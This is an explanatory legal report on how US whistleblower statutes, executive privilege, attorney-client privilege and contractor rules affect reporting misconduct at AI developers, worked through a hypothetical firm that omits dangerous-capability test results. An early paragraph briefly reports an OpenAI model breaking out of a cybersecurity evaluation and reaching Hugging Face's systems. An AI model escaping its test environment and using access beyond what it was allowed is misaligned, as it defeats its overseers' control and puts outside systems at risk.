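# Reporting AI developer misconduct when executive privilege or legal privilege is claimed

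## Who can withhold information about an AI developer, and from whom

A whistleblower is a person inside an organization, usually an employee, who reports wrongdoing or danger there to someone who can act on it. At an AI developer, the report may concern a model that could help with a cyberattack, or a safety test whose result never reached a customer or regulator. The company usually holds the documents that would prove the claim, and sometimes a federal agency or the White House has them too. Each has legal grounds for withholding some of these documents, but the grounds differ in who can invoke them and against whom.

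The United States has no single whistleblower statute. According to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), which argues for a broad new law, the federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers only government employees, the laws for private-sector staff mostly cover particular kinds of wrongdoing, and most state laws protect only reports that somebody broke the law. The paper gives the example of an OpenAI model that broke out of a cybersecurity evaluation in 2026 and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An employee who had foreseen this and warned a government body could not have been sure of protection. Bills written for AI staff were still pending in Congress in August 2026.

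A protected disclosure is a report that a statute shields from retaliation because of what it says, who makes it and who receives it. For employees of Defense Department contractors the main statute is section 4701 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Contractor employees*. It covers information that the employee reasonably believes is evidence of, among other things, gross mismanagement of a department contract, a violation of law related to one, or "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". The employee must also give the information to a recipient on the statute's list:

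- a member of Congress or a representative of a congressional committee
- an inspector general
- the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress
- a department employee responsible for overseeing or managing the contract
- an authorized official of the Justice Department or another law enforcement agency
- a court or grand jury
- a manager or other employee of the contractor whose job includes investigating or addressing misconduct

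Journalists and the general public are not on it.

An inspector general (IG) audits and investigates a federal agency from within and reports to both the agency's head and Congress. Seventy IGs operate under federal statutes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026). Most can subpoena documents and take complaints from agency employees, whose identities they must protect.

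### The grounds for withholding

Executive privilege is the president's constitutional power to withhold certain information from Congress, the courts and the public. It is qualified, meaning that a strong enough need for the information can overcome it. The text of the Constitution does not mention the privilege, but the Supreme Court recognized it in *United States v. Nixon* (1974), while still ordering President Nixon to hand over his tapes. The Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) is the Justice Department office whose legal opinions guide the executive branch but do not bind courts or Congress. Its *Applicability of Executive Privilege to Presidential Communications with Private Advisers* (2026) traces the practice to George Washington, who refused to give the House of Representatives his papers on the Jay Treaty negotiations. It also describes Aaron Burr's 1807 trial, where Chief Justice Marshall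 rejected Thomas Jefferson's view that a president is categorically immune from subpoena.

Two parts of executive privilege matter most for an AI company. The presidential communications privilege covers communications with the president or close advisers about official decisions. The deliberative process privilege is weaker and covers opinions and advice given inside agencies before a decision, but generally not facts. The Congressional Research Service observes that the executive branch often invokes the deliberative process privilege in congressional investigations, because it protects the decision-making that Congress is trying to understand.

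Only the president, or an official with authority to act for him, can assert executive privilege. Just Security's *What OLC's Latest Opinion Means for Congressional Oversight of the Private Sector* (2026) explains that a company cannot refuse a subpoena by claiming this privilege for its own messages. The privilege also does not belong to one president personally. A former president can apparently still assert it over communications from his own term, but the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Privilege and Presidential Communications* finds that his success depends heavily on the sitting president's support. A claim that seems strong under one administration may therefore weaken under the next.

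Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client, which can be a company, and its lawyers for the purpose of legal advice. When the company is the client, it holds the privilege. Its management decides whether to claim or waive it, and an engineer who took part in a privileged conversation cannot waive it on the company's behalf. The company can claim the privilege against opponents in court and government investigators. Congressional committees have long maintained that this privilege, which judges developed for the courts, does not bind them, though they often respect it.

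A trade secret is business information that has value because others do not know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Unpublished test methods can qualify, and so can a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how the model behaves. The company can sue a competitor or former employee who takes a trade secret. Trade secrecy is a much weaker defense against a subpoena, and usually lets the company request confidential handling but not refuse to comply.

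Classified information is information the executive branch has determined it must protect for national security. The government controls it even when a company holds the document, so a company with a classified assessment cannot release it. The information is withheld from anyone without both the required clearance and a need to know, which may include most of the company's own staff. Anyone who discloses it without authority risks prosecution. Some official routes remain open. For example, an inspector general can send certain classified complaints to Congress, the route at issue in a complaint about Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard.

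### Permission, protection and proof

Arguments about these powers often run together three questions that have separate answers:

1. May this person disclose this information to this recipient?
2. Does a statute protect the person if the employer retaliates?
3. Will the recipient obtain the underlying records?

Confidentiality agreements, trade-secret law and classification rules affect whether a person may disclose information. Protection from retaliation depends on statutes such as section 4701. Whether the recipient can obtain the records depends on its own powers, mainly subpoenas and contractual rights, and on the privileges that the holder of the records can claim.

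Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement and so put nearly $2 million in vested equity at risk, as Sayidali and colleagues recount. He was therefore not bound by the agreement, but refusing to sign gave him no statutory protection. OpenAI backed down in the face of press coverage.

A privilege claim mainly affects access to records. Suppose an employee of a defense contractor tells a Senate committee's staff that the company misreported a test, and the company then refuses to hand over its lawyers' emails about it. The committee may never see the emails. The employee may still have been free to speak, and may also be protected, because protection under section 4701 of the U.S. Code depends on what the employee reasonably believed and whom they told, not on whether the recipient obtains proof. If the employee hands over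 the emails instead of describing what happened in the test, the privilege more directly affects whether the disclosure is permitted.

Conversely, an employee who posts the test files on the internet makes them public but gets no protection from section 4701 for doing so.

### Three positions of an AI company

An AI company's dealings with the government partly determine what it can withhold. It may be a purely private firm, a government contractor or an adviser to the White House, and a large developer can be both a contractor and an adviser. Privileges attach to particular communications, so the company's role alone doesn't determine whether all of its files are privileged.

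A developer with no government business relies on attorney-client privilege, trade-secret law and staff confidentiality agreements to withhold information. Executive privilege does not ordinarily apply. Just Security notes that congressional committees investigating the executive branch have often asked companies for their side of the correspondence for this reason. Axios' *DOJ seeks to shield Trump advisers from Dem probes* (2026) reported that Democrats planned to do this on a larger scale by subpoenaing companies, colleges and private citizens if they won enough seats in November 2026. Democrats then won both chambers. Inspectors general have little power over such a firm because they oversee agencies and their programs.

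A government contract changes that. An agency's IG generally has authority only over that agency, but the Congressional Research Service says this authority can extend to outside parties such as contractors and grantees. The National Archives IG, for example, audited how certain grantees had used their money. Contract work may also bring classified information and agency evaluations of the company's product into the company. The government can claim deliberative process privilege over those evaluations.

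Contractors have faced a further constraint since November 20, 2026, when President Trump issued *Protecting the Executive's Privileges and Enhancing Efficiencies in Federal Contracting* (White House, 2026) as Executive Order 14438. According to Mayer Brown's *President Trump Orders Federal Contractors To Route Congressional Requests* (2026), a contractor must immediately notify the White House and its contracting agency of any congressional request about its communications or work with the executive branch. It must then follow their instructions to withhold communications that either has determined are privileged. If it fails to comply, agencies must consider ending its contracts or barring it from new ones.

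The executive order covers privileged communications, not every record of a contract, and does not itself make any communication privileged, according to the National Law Review's *New Executive Order Puts Government Contractors Between the White House and Congress* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *New Executive Order* (2026) adds that the order offers no express safe harbor from contempt of Congress, so a company that obeys the White House can still be prosecuted for defying a subpoena. MeriTalk's *Trump Contractor Order Draws House Democratic Pushback, Raises Legal Questions* reported that lawyers at Crowell & Moring and Snell & Wilmer also questioned whether a contractor can safely rely on an agency's finding of privilege instead of the president's.

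More important for a whistleblower, the order's duties fall on companies that receive congressional requests, not on an employee who approaches a member of Congress unprompted. An executive order also cannot remove members of Congress from the recipients that section 4701 names. The order may still discourage whistleblowing at a company whose revenue depends on federal contracts.

The presidential communications privilege can apply when the president or his close advisers consult an AI company's executives. OLC's August 2026 opinion concluded that it can cover advice from people outside the government. The president can then try to withhold even a message stored on the company's own servers. No inspector general (IG) has a general mandate over such exchanges. The White House has no IG, and an agency's IG has authority over a private company mainly through that agency's contracts and grants.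 Congress has sometimes created special IGs to investigate one subject across agencies, such as the reconstruction of Afghanistan, but the Congressional Research Service found none operating in the summer of 2026.

### The worked case

In a hypothetical case, a safety engineer works for an AI developer that has a contract with the Defense Department. The developer has run dangerous-capability tests, which measure whether a model could give serious help with threats such as a cyberattack or a biological weapon. The engineer finds that the developer left results of these tests out of a report to the department. Four records are relevant to the omission.

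| Record in the hypothetical case | Possible ground for withholding | Who can invoke it |
|---|---|---|
| The raw test results | Trade secret, confidentiality agreement | The company |
| A company lawyer's memo | Attorney-client privilege | The company |
| The chief executive's message to a senior presidential adviser about the model's release date | Presidential communications privilege | The president, or an official authorized to act for him |
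| A classified agency assessment | Classification; deliberative process privilege for opinions and advice that preceded a decision | The executive branch |

The company has the weakest case for withholding the raw results. They are facts about a product that the department is paying for, and a trade-secret claim would at most affect how the department handles them. The status of the chief executive's message is less clear. Lawfare's *Primer on Executive Privilege and the Executive Branch Approach to Congressional Oversight* describes the executive branch's view that the presidential communications privilege extends to information that others give senior presidential advisers in connection with the president's decisions. A message about a release date may or may not qualify. The November order adds to the uncertainty, because lawyers at Arnold & Porter, whose analysis MeriTalk also reported,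 found it unclear whether the order applies to exchanges unrelated to contract performance, such as policy discussions.

Whether section 4701 would protect the hypothetical engineer depends on what required the developer to report the results and on which agency the contract is with. The omission counts as a violation related to the contract if a law, rule or regulation required the report. If only a term of the contract did, the engineer might do better to rely on the statute's other categories, such as a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. If the contract is with one of the department's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, the section does not cover a disclosure that relates to the agency's activities or that came out of work for it, so the engineer would need another statute.

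The hypothetical engineer can describe the central fact, that the report to the department omits some test results, without handing over any of the four records. The department already has the report, and its inspector general, one of the recipients listed in section 4701, can subpoena the developer for the missing results.

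## Checking a claim of executive privilege over an AI company's communications

The hypothetical engineer can report the missing test results without the chief executive's message to the presidential adviser. An overseer would want the message to find out what the White House had been told about the model, and the White House may respond by claiming executive privilege. The five questions below test that claim, starting with the simplest, because a claim that fails one usually fails altogether.

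1. Did the president, or an official with authority to act for him, assert the privilege?
2. Which component of the privilege does the assertion rely on?
3. Does the record meet that component's conditions?
4. Is the record still confidential?
5. Does the requester's need for the information outweigh the president's interest in withholding it?

### Who asserted the privilege

If a company's lawyer writes to a committee that executive privilege may cover some messages, nobody has yet asserted the privilege. Under the executive branch's procedure, which President Reagan set in a 1982 memorandum, nobody may invoke the privilege against Congress without the president's specific authorization. The document to look for is a letter from the president, or from an official writing on his authority, that identifies the records and claims the privilege over them.

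Agencies often withhold records without such a letter, saying the president needs time to decide whether to assert privilege, which lawyers call a protective claim. Co-Equal, which supports congressional oversight, lists protective claims among the methods the first Trump administration used to resist Congress, and says those methods often worked. Shaub (2020), a law professor who handled such disputes as an OLC lawyer, argues that the executive branch's privilege doctrine leaves Congress largely powerless in these disputes, partly because few court rulings constrain the doctrine.

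A private company under subpoena has less room to delay, because it cannot assert executive privilege itself. Executive Order 14438 makes an assertion harder for contractors to check. The order leaves open how officials will determine what is privileged, according to National Law Review's *A Highwire Act* (2026). An agency might tell a contractor that a message is privileged before anyone has asked the president.

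### Why the component matters

The two main components of executive privilege differ in how they treat facts and allegations of misconduct. Under the deliberative process privilege, an agency can withhold an official's opinion that a model is too risky to buy, but it must normally release the test scores behind that opinion unless the two cannot be separated. Courts also routinely reject this privilege when they have reason to believe that the records will provide information about government misconduct. The presidential communications privilege covers a whole document, including its facts, and an allegation of misconduct alone does not defeat the privilege.

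The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, explained the difference in *In re Sealed Case* (1997). A grand jury investigating Mike Espy, President Clinton's former agriculture secretary, had subpoenaed the White House's file on its own inquiry into him. The court held that the presidential component protects documents that the president's advisers wrote, or "solicited and received" from others, while preparing advice for him, even if he never saw them. It covers facts because it protects the president's decision-making as a whole, and the facts his advisers gathered can reveal which options he was considering. The deliberative process privilege mainly protects candid discussion among officials, and an agency does less harm to that discussion by releasing a test score.

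The court extended the privilege only to the president's immediate White House advisers and those members of their staff who have broad and significant responsibility for preparing advice to him. In *Judicial Watch v. Department of Justice* (2004), the same court refused to apply it to Justice Department pardon documents that the president's office had not solicited and received.

Executive privilege also has components for national security, foreign affairs and law enforcement information. The national security component could cover a classified assessment of an AI model, or intelligence such as the report subject to a privilege claim in the complaint about Gabbard.

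### The August 2026 opinion on private advisers

*United States v. Nixon* and *In re Sealed Case* concerned the president's own staff. An AI company's chief executive works for someone else, so the third question, whether the record meets the component's conditions, depends on whether the privilege covers outsiders at all. The White House Counsel, the president's official lawyer, put that question to OLC without naming an adviser or a subject. In its opinion of August 10, 2026, OLC answered that the presidential component can cover a communication with an outsider if the communication:

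- relates to official presidential decision-making
- involves or reflects communications with the president or his direct advisers
- is confidential

OLC defined a private adviser as anyone outside the executive branch whom the president consults, so the head of an AI company can be one.

The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) relied mainly on the need for candor. In *Nixon*, the Supreme Court reasoned that people who expect publicity temper what they say, and that the president's decisions suffer as a result. OLC argued that outsiders may need confidentiality even more than officials do. The Constitution lets the president demand written opinions from department heads, who have also sworn an oath and are already publicly tied to his policies. An outsider can decline to give advice, and may do so if unpopular advice could become public and harm their business.

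OLC also described a long history of presidents seeking outside advice. Andrew Jackson had his informal "Kitchen Cabinet", Franklin Roosevelt consulted a group of academics, and J.P. Morgan advised Grover Cleveland during the gold shortage of 1895. These examples are good evidence that presidents consult outsiders, but weaker evidence that they can keep the consultations from Congress.

Two executive branch precedents bear more directly on the question. In 2007 Congress was investigating the dismissal of several US Attorneys, the chief federal prosecutors in their districts. Acting Attorney General Paul Clement concluded that President George W. Bush could assert privilege over White House communications with outsiders about the dismissals, because they were confidential and concerned a presidential decision. In 1974 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) had considered a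 statute regulating committees of outside experts that advise the government. It thought executive privilege probably did not invalidate the statute's regulation of presidential committees as a whole, but could limit particular rules, such as the requirement to meet in public. It reasoned that an official who can claim privilege for advice from his staff should also be able to claim it for advice from a private committee.

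Under the 2026 opinion, the privilege covers communications with the president and those that he or his direct advisers solicited and received. It therefore leaves out people too remote from him to reveal his deliberations. It also does not cover his personal or other non-official affairs.

In a footnote, OLC left open what protects other White House officials' exchanges with private persons, because the White House had asked only about the president's own communications. This matters to companies because, as Just Security notes, many will have dealt with senior officials and never with the president. The second condition does mention direct advisers, so a committee and the White House could disagree about whether the opinion covers a message that went no further than an adviser.

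### Objections to the opinion

Critics object first that no court has ruled on whether the privilege covers private advisers. OLC wrote that courts had recognized this, but Executive Functions, a newsletter on presidential power, calls that claim misleading. In *In re Sealed Case*, the D.C. Circuit mentioned documents that advisers receive from "others" without saying who that includes. In *Association of American Physicians and Surgeons v. Clinton* (1993), about the health care task force that Hillary Clinton chaired, the court read a statute narrowly to avoid a constitutional conflict. It did not decide whether anyone could refuse a subpoena for such a group's communications. The 2007 opinion mainly concerned contacts with members of Congress and came from the Justice Department itself.

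OLC can reply that the reasoning of *In re Sealed Case* fits outsiders. The court wanted advisers to be free to obtain information from all knowledgeable sources, and on a technical subject such as AI, many of those sources work for companies. But the court also wanted the privilege construed as narrowly as the confidentiality of presidential decision-making allows. A judge who accepted OLC's conclusion would be extending the law, and according to Executive Functions, judges have no reason to defer to OLC. A federal judge had already blocked an OLC opinion on presidential records in May 2026, according to a letter that the Office of Senator Schiff (2026) published.

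The ten Democratic senators who signed that letter also object that private advisers are not the president's subordinates. These advisers take no oath to support the Constitution, and federal ethics and record-keeping laws do not bind them. The senators argue that the privilege would let private citizens shape policy without answering to Congress or voters. OLC replies that the adviser's status does not matter because the privilege belongs to the president, and it cites the lack of an oath as a reason outsiders need more confidentiality. OLC explains how the president benefits from an outsider's candid advice but does not address the loss of accountability, which is more serious when the adviser runs a company with a stake in the decision.

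The third objection, and the one most likely to matter for an AI company, is that lobbying is not advice. Just Security expects the first condition to exclude most corporate contacts with the White House, because a company that asks for a waiver, license or contract is seeking a private benefit. It also considers someone speaking for a company less plausible as a private adviser than someone the president consults personally.

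The Supreme Court made a similar distinction in *Department of the Interior v. Klamath Water Users Protective Association* (2001). The case arose under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request agency records but exempts some internal deliberations. Several courts had treated outside consultants' advice as internal. The Supreme Court refused to do the same for letters from Native American tribes, because the tribes were pressing their own claims to water that others also wanted. OLC cited *Klamath* in a footnote but set these cases aside on the ground that they depended on the statute's wording. A committee could still argue that if the statute's exemption does not cover self-interested requests, the constitutional privilege should not cover them either.

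OLC's opinion does not discuss lobbying, but one of its analogies suggests that executive privilege could cover it. OLC cited rulings that legislators' own privilege covers their meetings with political interest groups. If a court accepted the comparison, the White House could argue that a company's request was also information for a presidential decision. Many messages would mix information with lobbying, as when a company's chief executive answers a question about cybersecurity and adds a paragraph against a proposed rule.

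### Loss of confidentiality

The fourth question has two parts, because the communication must have been confidential when it was made and the president must have kept it confidential. A chief executive who copied investors on a message would have difficulty calling it confidential. A president who posts the substance of a conversation on social media loses the privilege over what he posted.

In OLC's view, only an authorized and deliberate disclosure ends executive privilege, and only for the passages disclosed. The White House could therefore release half of a message and withhold the rest. OLC applies the same rule to documents that the executive branch gives Congress in a negotiation, arguing that officials would otherwise stop compromising. Attorney-client privilege is often lost more broadly, because disclosing one document can end the privilege for others on the same subject.

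On this reading, an employee does not end the president's privilege by giving a committee a copy of a message without authorization. The committee would have the text, but the White House could still contest its use.

### When need outweighs the privilege

A court can override a valid claim of privilege, and what the requester must show depends on the proceeding. In *Nixon*, a special prosecutor wanted the tapes for the criminal trial of the president's former associates. The Supreme Court held that the president's general interest in confidentiality had to give way to the specific need for evidence in a pending trial. It suggested that military or diplomatic secrets would deserve far more protection, and said it was not deciding how to treat civil lawsuits or disputes with Congress. *In re Sealed Case* added that someone seeking evidence for a criminal matter must show that the documents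 probably contain important evidence and that it is not available elsewhere.

Congress faces a harder test, from *Senate Select Committee v. Nixon* (1974). The Senate committee investigating Watergate sued for recordings of five of the president's conversations. The D.C. Circuit required it to show that the recordings were "demonstrably critical" to its work, and the committee failed, partly because the House Judiciary Committee, which was considering impeachment, already had copies. The judges also reasoned that lawmakers can usually draft a law without establishing exactly who said what.

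This test gives a committee reason to seek a company's other records first. If those records establish what happened, the court may find the privileged message unnecessary. The hypothetical engineer's report would reduce the need for the message as proof that results were missing, but it could also strengthen the committee's case for obtaining the message by giving it a specific reason to ask whether the White House knew.

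Executive privilege does not cover information about the president's private affairs, but access to it is still limited. In *Trump v. Mazars* (2020), the Supreme Court required judges to examine congressional subpoenas for a president's personal papers with special care, even when a bank or accounting firm holds the papers.

### When Congress subpoenas the company

A congressional inquiry usually begins with a letter asking the company to produce documents voluntarily. The company's lawyers then negotiate with committee staff over dates, subjects and the order of production. Just Security expects that companies will now also ask the White House about messages that might meet OLC's conditions, and warns that staff who see this as delay may turn to a subpoena sooner.

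The staff may ask for a privilege log, a list of the withheld records that gives the date, sender, recipients and ground for withholding for each. A log lets them test a claim without reading the messages. If the log lists forty emails between a company lobbyist and an agency's procurement office, the presidential component almost certainly does not apply.

Even after the president formally asserts the privilege, a company under congressional subpoena generally cannot ask a judge in advance whether the assertion is valid. The Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause bars most lawsuits against members of Congress over legislative acts, which include issuing subpoenas. The company may have to refuse to comply before it can defend its refusal in court.

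The executive branch can sometimes sue to stop a company from complying with a congressional subpoena. In the 1970s a House subcommittee subpoenaed AT&T for the government's letters requesting national security wiretaps, and the Justice Department sued to block the company from handing them over. In *United States v. AT&T* the D.C. Circuit avoided ruling for either side and pushed the two branches to negotiate. OLC cites the case because the court recognized the government's interest in confidential material that a private company held. Such a lawsuit would at least give a company facing conflicting demands from the two branches a court order to follow.

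If the company refuses, the committee can seek a civil court order requiring it to comply, though getting one may take years. The committee can also ask the full House or Senate to hold the company or an executive in contempt and refer the matter to the Justice Department. Criminal contempt of Congress is a misdemeanor punishable by up to one year in prison.

The prosecution needs to prove only that the witness deliberately failed to comply with a valid subpoena. An honest but mistaken belief that executive privilege applied is no defense. According to Just Security, a company that followed its lawyers' advice could still face criminal liability if a court found that the president never properly invoked the privilege, that the message did not qualify for it, or that the committee's need outweighed it.

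Peter Navarro, a trade adviser in Trump's first term, refused to comply with a subpoena from the House committee investigating the January 6, 2021 attack on the Capitol. He claimed that executive privilege excused him, but the trial judge found no evidence that Trump had asserted it. A jury convicted Navarro in 2023, and he served four months in prison. The D.C. Circuit again considered executive privilege and good-faith dealings with Congress in *United States v. Navarro*. *Congressional Subpoenas* (Martin, 2026) discusses the case for companies facing similar demands. Crowell & Moring reads recent case law to mean that even a witness with a valid privilege must appear before Congress to claim it.

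The Justice Department decides whether to prosecute, and under the current administration it would probably not charge a company for obeying the White House. But federal prosecutors generally have five years to bring charges, so a later administration could. *Trump's new contractor executive order is an affront to Congress' oversight authority* (Tillipman, 2026) describes contractors as choosing between risking the survival of their business now and facing contempt proceedings later.

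Either chamber of Congress can also have a witness arrested without the Justice Department's involvement, under a power called inherent contempt. IBTimes UK's *White House Blocks Federal Employees From Answering Subpoenas Without Prior Counsel Office Approval* notes that a presidential pardon would not necessarily prevent such an arrest. Congress has not used the power since the 1930s, so it is a weak threat in practice.

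### The White House position in November 2026

In a Bloomberg interview quoted in Political Wire's *White House Won't Commit to Obeying Subpoenas* (2026), White House Counsel Will Scharf said that executive privilege may cover company executives who have had contact with Trump, and he would not commit the White House to complying with subpoenas. He spoke in the weeks after the November 3 elections, before the new Democratic majorities took office. UNN's *The White House is preparing to ignore subpoenas from Democrats in Congress* (2026), which also draws on the interview, adds that Scharf said compliance would depend on the subpoena and the nature of the investigation.

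As reported, his statement about executives is broader than OLC's opinion. Contact with the president meets at most part of one condition. The White House would still have to show that a particular message was confidential and concerned an official decision.

Scharf made a different argument in a November 9 letter to Representative Robert Garcia, the likely next chair of the House Oversight Committee. Yeni Şafak's *White House counsel warns incoming Oversight chair Garcia over 'abusive' subpoenas* quotes him as writing that Congress may investigate only to aid legislation, and that using subpoenas to intimidate officials "may cross the line into blatant criminality." This argument challenges Congress's authority to request records, so it would apply even to records that no privilege covers. It would be a weak objection to investigating the hypothetical omission, because Congress can plainly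 legislate on safety testing in defense contracts.

In a November 16 memo, Scharf told agency lawyers that staff must get approval from two White House offices before agreeing to appear before any congressional committee. He described this as an established consultation process, but Sheppard's *The Stiff Arm Is Out Already* (2026), a law firm's commentary, calls the requirement unprecedented in modern times and predicts that committees will turn to companies instead. The memo does not assert privilege over any record or apply to company employees. In the hypothetical case, the Defense Department official who received the incomplete report would need White House approval before agreeing to testify, but the engineer would not.

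Executive Order 14438 followed four days later and brought contractors into the dispute. In a fact sheet quoted in CBS News' *Trump's new executive order tells federal contractors to check with White House*, the White House presents the order as a response to congressional leaders "harassing private companies that contract with the federal government." The National Law Review's commentary predicts legal challenges based on the limits of federal procurement law, Congress's subpoena power and contractors' right to free speech.

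### The Epshteyn subpoenas

The lawsuit closest to testing OLC's theory is one the American Bar Association (ABA) filed in June 2025 over Trump's executive orders against law firms whose clients and causes he opposed. The ABA subpoenaed Boris Epshteyn, Trump's personal lawyer and an adviser outside the government, for documents and testimony about the orders and the settlements some firms had reached.

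*DOJ Looks To Block ABA's Trump Adviser Subpoenas* (Karp, 2026) reported in July that the government had asked a federal court in New York to block the subpoenas, arguing that any communication between a presidential adviser and the president is privileged. According to Executive Functions, the government also declined to confirm or deny that Trump had received advice from any outsider about the orders. That makes the third question almost impossible to answer, because a judge cannot easily decide whether a communication met the conditions if nobody will confirm it took place.

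About a week after OLC published its opinion, the Justice Department went further in the main case in Washington, where Judge Amir Ali had ordered the government to identify the people who drafted the orders. Above the Law reported that the department formally asserted the presidential communications privilege over their names, arguing that naming them would expose them to public shaming and discourage candid advice. If courts accepted that argument, the White House could withhold the names that make a privilege log useful.

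The government also relies on the Supreme Court's 2004 energy task force decision, under which judges should be wary of forcing a president to assert privilege against overly broad requests. The ABA's lawyer argued at a June hearing that it does not really apply to communications with people outside the White House, according to Law & Crime's *Another 'impasse' in discovery has Trump's 'uniquely dangerous' orders under the microscope*.

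On November 16 Judge Ali ordered the White House to produce records. The New Republic's *Karoline Leavitt's Words Come Back to Bite Trump in Legal Fight* says the order covers all drafts, memos and communications related to the orders against the firms. But a Reuters report, published in Arabic as Emarat Al Youm's *قاض يلزم البيت الأبيض بتسليم سجلات في دعوى بشأن ملاحقة ترامب لشركات* (2026), says the judge refused some requests for the time being and left the privilege question undecided. LaRowe's *Trump Admin Seeks To Block ABA Depos Of WH Officials* (2026) reports that three days after the order, the White House was still citing privilege to oppose the questioning of senior officials.

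No court had ruled on the Epshteyn subpoenas by early November. *DOJ Says Trump Adviser Needn't Answer ABA Subpoenas Yet* (Foretek, 2026) reported on November 3 that the Justice Department argued he need not respond until a judge decided the department's request to block them. Executive Functions expects a preliminary order from the Supreme Court, perhaps in this case, to settle the private-adviser question, at least for a long time. Even a ruling for the government would not automatically cover companies, because Epshteyn is one of Trump's lawyers, while an AI developer's chief executive has separate commercial interests.

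### The chief executive's message

In the hypothetical case, the chief executive wrote to a senior presidential adviser about the model's release date. The company ordinarily chooses that date, so the message meets OLC's first condition only if it informed a decision by the president. If the president was considering an order requiring government tests before release, and the adviser asked the chief executive how long the tests would take, the reply would be solicited advice. If the chief executive instead wrote unprompted to ask the White House to postpone the order until the model was on sale, he would be requesting a favor.

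The table assumes that the message was confidential and that the president has formally asserted the privilege.

| Recipient in the hypothetical case | Solicited advice | Request for a favor |
|---|---|---|
| The president | Strongest claim under OLC's opinion, but no court has ruled on private advisers | Disputed: the message reached the president, but a committee could call it lobbying |
| A senior presidential adviser | Plausible under *In re Sealed Case*; OLC did not decide the point | Weak, because the adviser did not solicit the message |
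| A Defense Department official | Presidential component unlikely to apply; the deliberative process privilege might cover advice but generally not facts | Weak under either component |

Whether the presidential component covers a communication depends more on the recipient's role than on their title. If a Defense Department official passed the chief executive's reply to the White House at an adviser's request, that copy could be covered. A copy sent to a White House assistant with no significant part in advising the president might not be.

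If the message also mentions the omitted test results and qualifies as a presidential communication, the privilege can cover that mention along with the rest. The raw results are a separate record, which the company created for its own purposes before anyone wrote to the White House. Quoting a score from them to an adviser does not make them presidential communications, and an overseer can still ask for them.

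A Senate committee would struggle to show that it needed the message to prove the omission, because the raw results and the developer's report would already prove it. Its case would be stronger if it were investigating whether the White House knew of the results and let the release go ahead. Even then, the committee would have to explain why other evidence, such as the chief executive's testimony about what he knew, was not enough.

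The government may also have a copy of the message. If the chief executive sent a text to the adviser's personal phone, the Presidential Records Act requires the adviser to copy or forward it to an official account within 20 days. Judge John Bates found in May 2026 that White House guidance on personal devices probably violated the act because it didn't provide for preserving such messages, according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Officials Must Comply with Presidential Records Act*. The company should preserve its own copy while the dispute lasts, because a claim of privilege over a message doesn't permit anyone to delete it.

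## Separating reportable facts from the company's legal privilege and confidentiality agreements

In the hypothetical case, the developer controls the raw test results and the company lawyer's memo, and the White House has no claim to either. The developer can try to keep them from outsiders through attorney-client privilege and confidentiality agreements, which follow separate rules. For example, an engineer who describes a failed test that no lawyer discussed may breach a confidentiality agreement without revealing anything privileged.

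### Communications and facts

The leading case on a company's legal privilege is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). Accountants found that a foreign subsidiary of Upjohn, a drug manufacturer, had paid foreign officials to win business. Upjohn's chief lawyer sent managers a questionnaire about such payments and interviewed employees. The Internal Revenue Service then demanded the answers and the interview notes. A lower court had limited the privilege to conversations with senior managers who could act on the legal advice. The Supreme Court rejected that limit because junior employees often have the information a company's lawyer needs.

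Privilege covers what an employee tells the company's lawyer so that the company can get legal advice, but it does not cover the underlying facts. If an engineer tells a company lawyer that a model produced working attack code in a test, an investigator can ask what the model did but cannot demand to know what the engineer told the lawyer.

A lawyer's notes do not lose their protection just because they contain facts. McGuireWoods' *Upjohn's Potentially Ambiguous Statement Leads Another Litigant Astray* (2025) describes a former deputy sheriff in Colorado who said the county had failed to accommodate her hearing disability. She asked for the notes of the county's lawyer who had investigated her claim, citing *Upjohn* for the point that facts are not privileged. She could learn the same facts by questioning the witnesses instead.

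Such notes may also be work product, which is material that a lawyer or client prepares in anticipation of litigation. An opponent can sometimes obtain the factual parts by showing that it has a substantial need for them and cannot reasonably get the equivalent elsewhere. Notes that reveal a lawyer's thinking have much stronger protection.

A document that existed before anyone consulted a lawyer does not become privileged when someone sends it to one. Copying a lawyer on an email does not make it privileged either, unless the email's purpose is to get or give legal advice.

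A copyright lawsuit against OpenAI shows how a company can treat non-privileged facts as if they were privileged. In 2018 an OpenAI employee downloaded pirated books, which the company turned into two datasets for training its models. It deleted the datasets in 2022. OpenAI's lawyers first told the plaintiffs that the reason was "non-use", and later argued that every reason for the deletion was privileged. They also instructed an OpenAI witness not to answer questions about non-privileged facts. Judge Sidney Stein (2026), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, called that instruction improper. But he held that OpenAI had not waived its privilege by giving non-use as a reason, because the statement revealed no legal advice. The plaintiffs had spent ten months on the dispute and did not get the lawyers' messages.

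### Who can give up the privilege

Management's power to waive a company's privilege passes to whoever takes control of the company. In *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Weintraub* (1985), the Supreme Court held that a bankruptcy trustee could waive the privilege for conversations held under the old managers. An executive who relies on the privilege to keep a decision secret therefore depends on later managers continuing to claim it.

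A company can also lose the privilege by arguing that it believed its conduct was lawful, because it may then have to disclose the legal advice behind that belief. OpenAI avoided this in the copyright case by promising not to make such an argument. The hypothetical developer would run the same risk if it told a court that it had left out the test results in good faith on its lawyers' advice.

If an employee leaks a privileged memo, the company can ask a court to order its return. The leak may also slow an investigation, because government lawyers who receive a document that looks privileged often pass it to a separate filter team so that the investigators don't read something they might not be allowed to use.

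In-house lawyers have less freedom to report than engineers, because professional rules require them to keep their client's information confidential. The American Bar Association's model rules, which most states have adopted in some form, generally require a lawyer who learns of serious illegality at a client company to raise it internally, if necessary with the board. If the board fails to address a clear violation, the lawyer may disclose what is needed to prevent substantial injury to the company. The rules also permit disclosure to prevent reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm.

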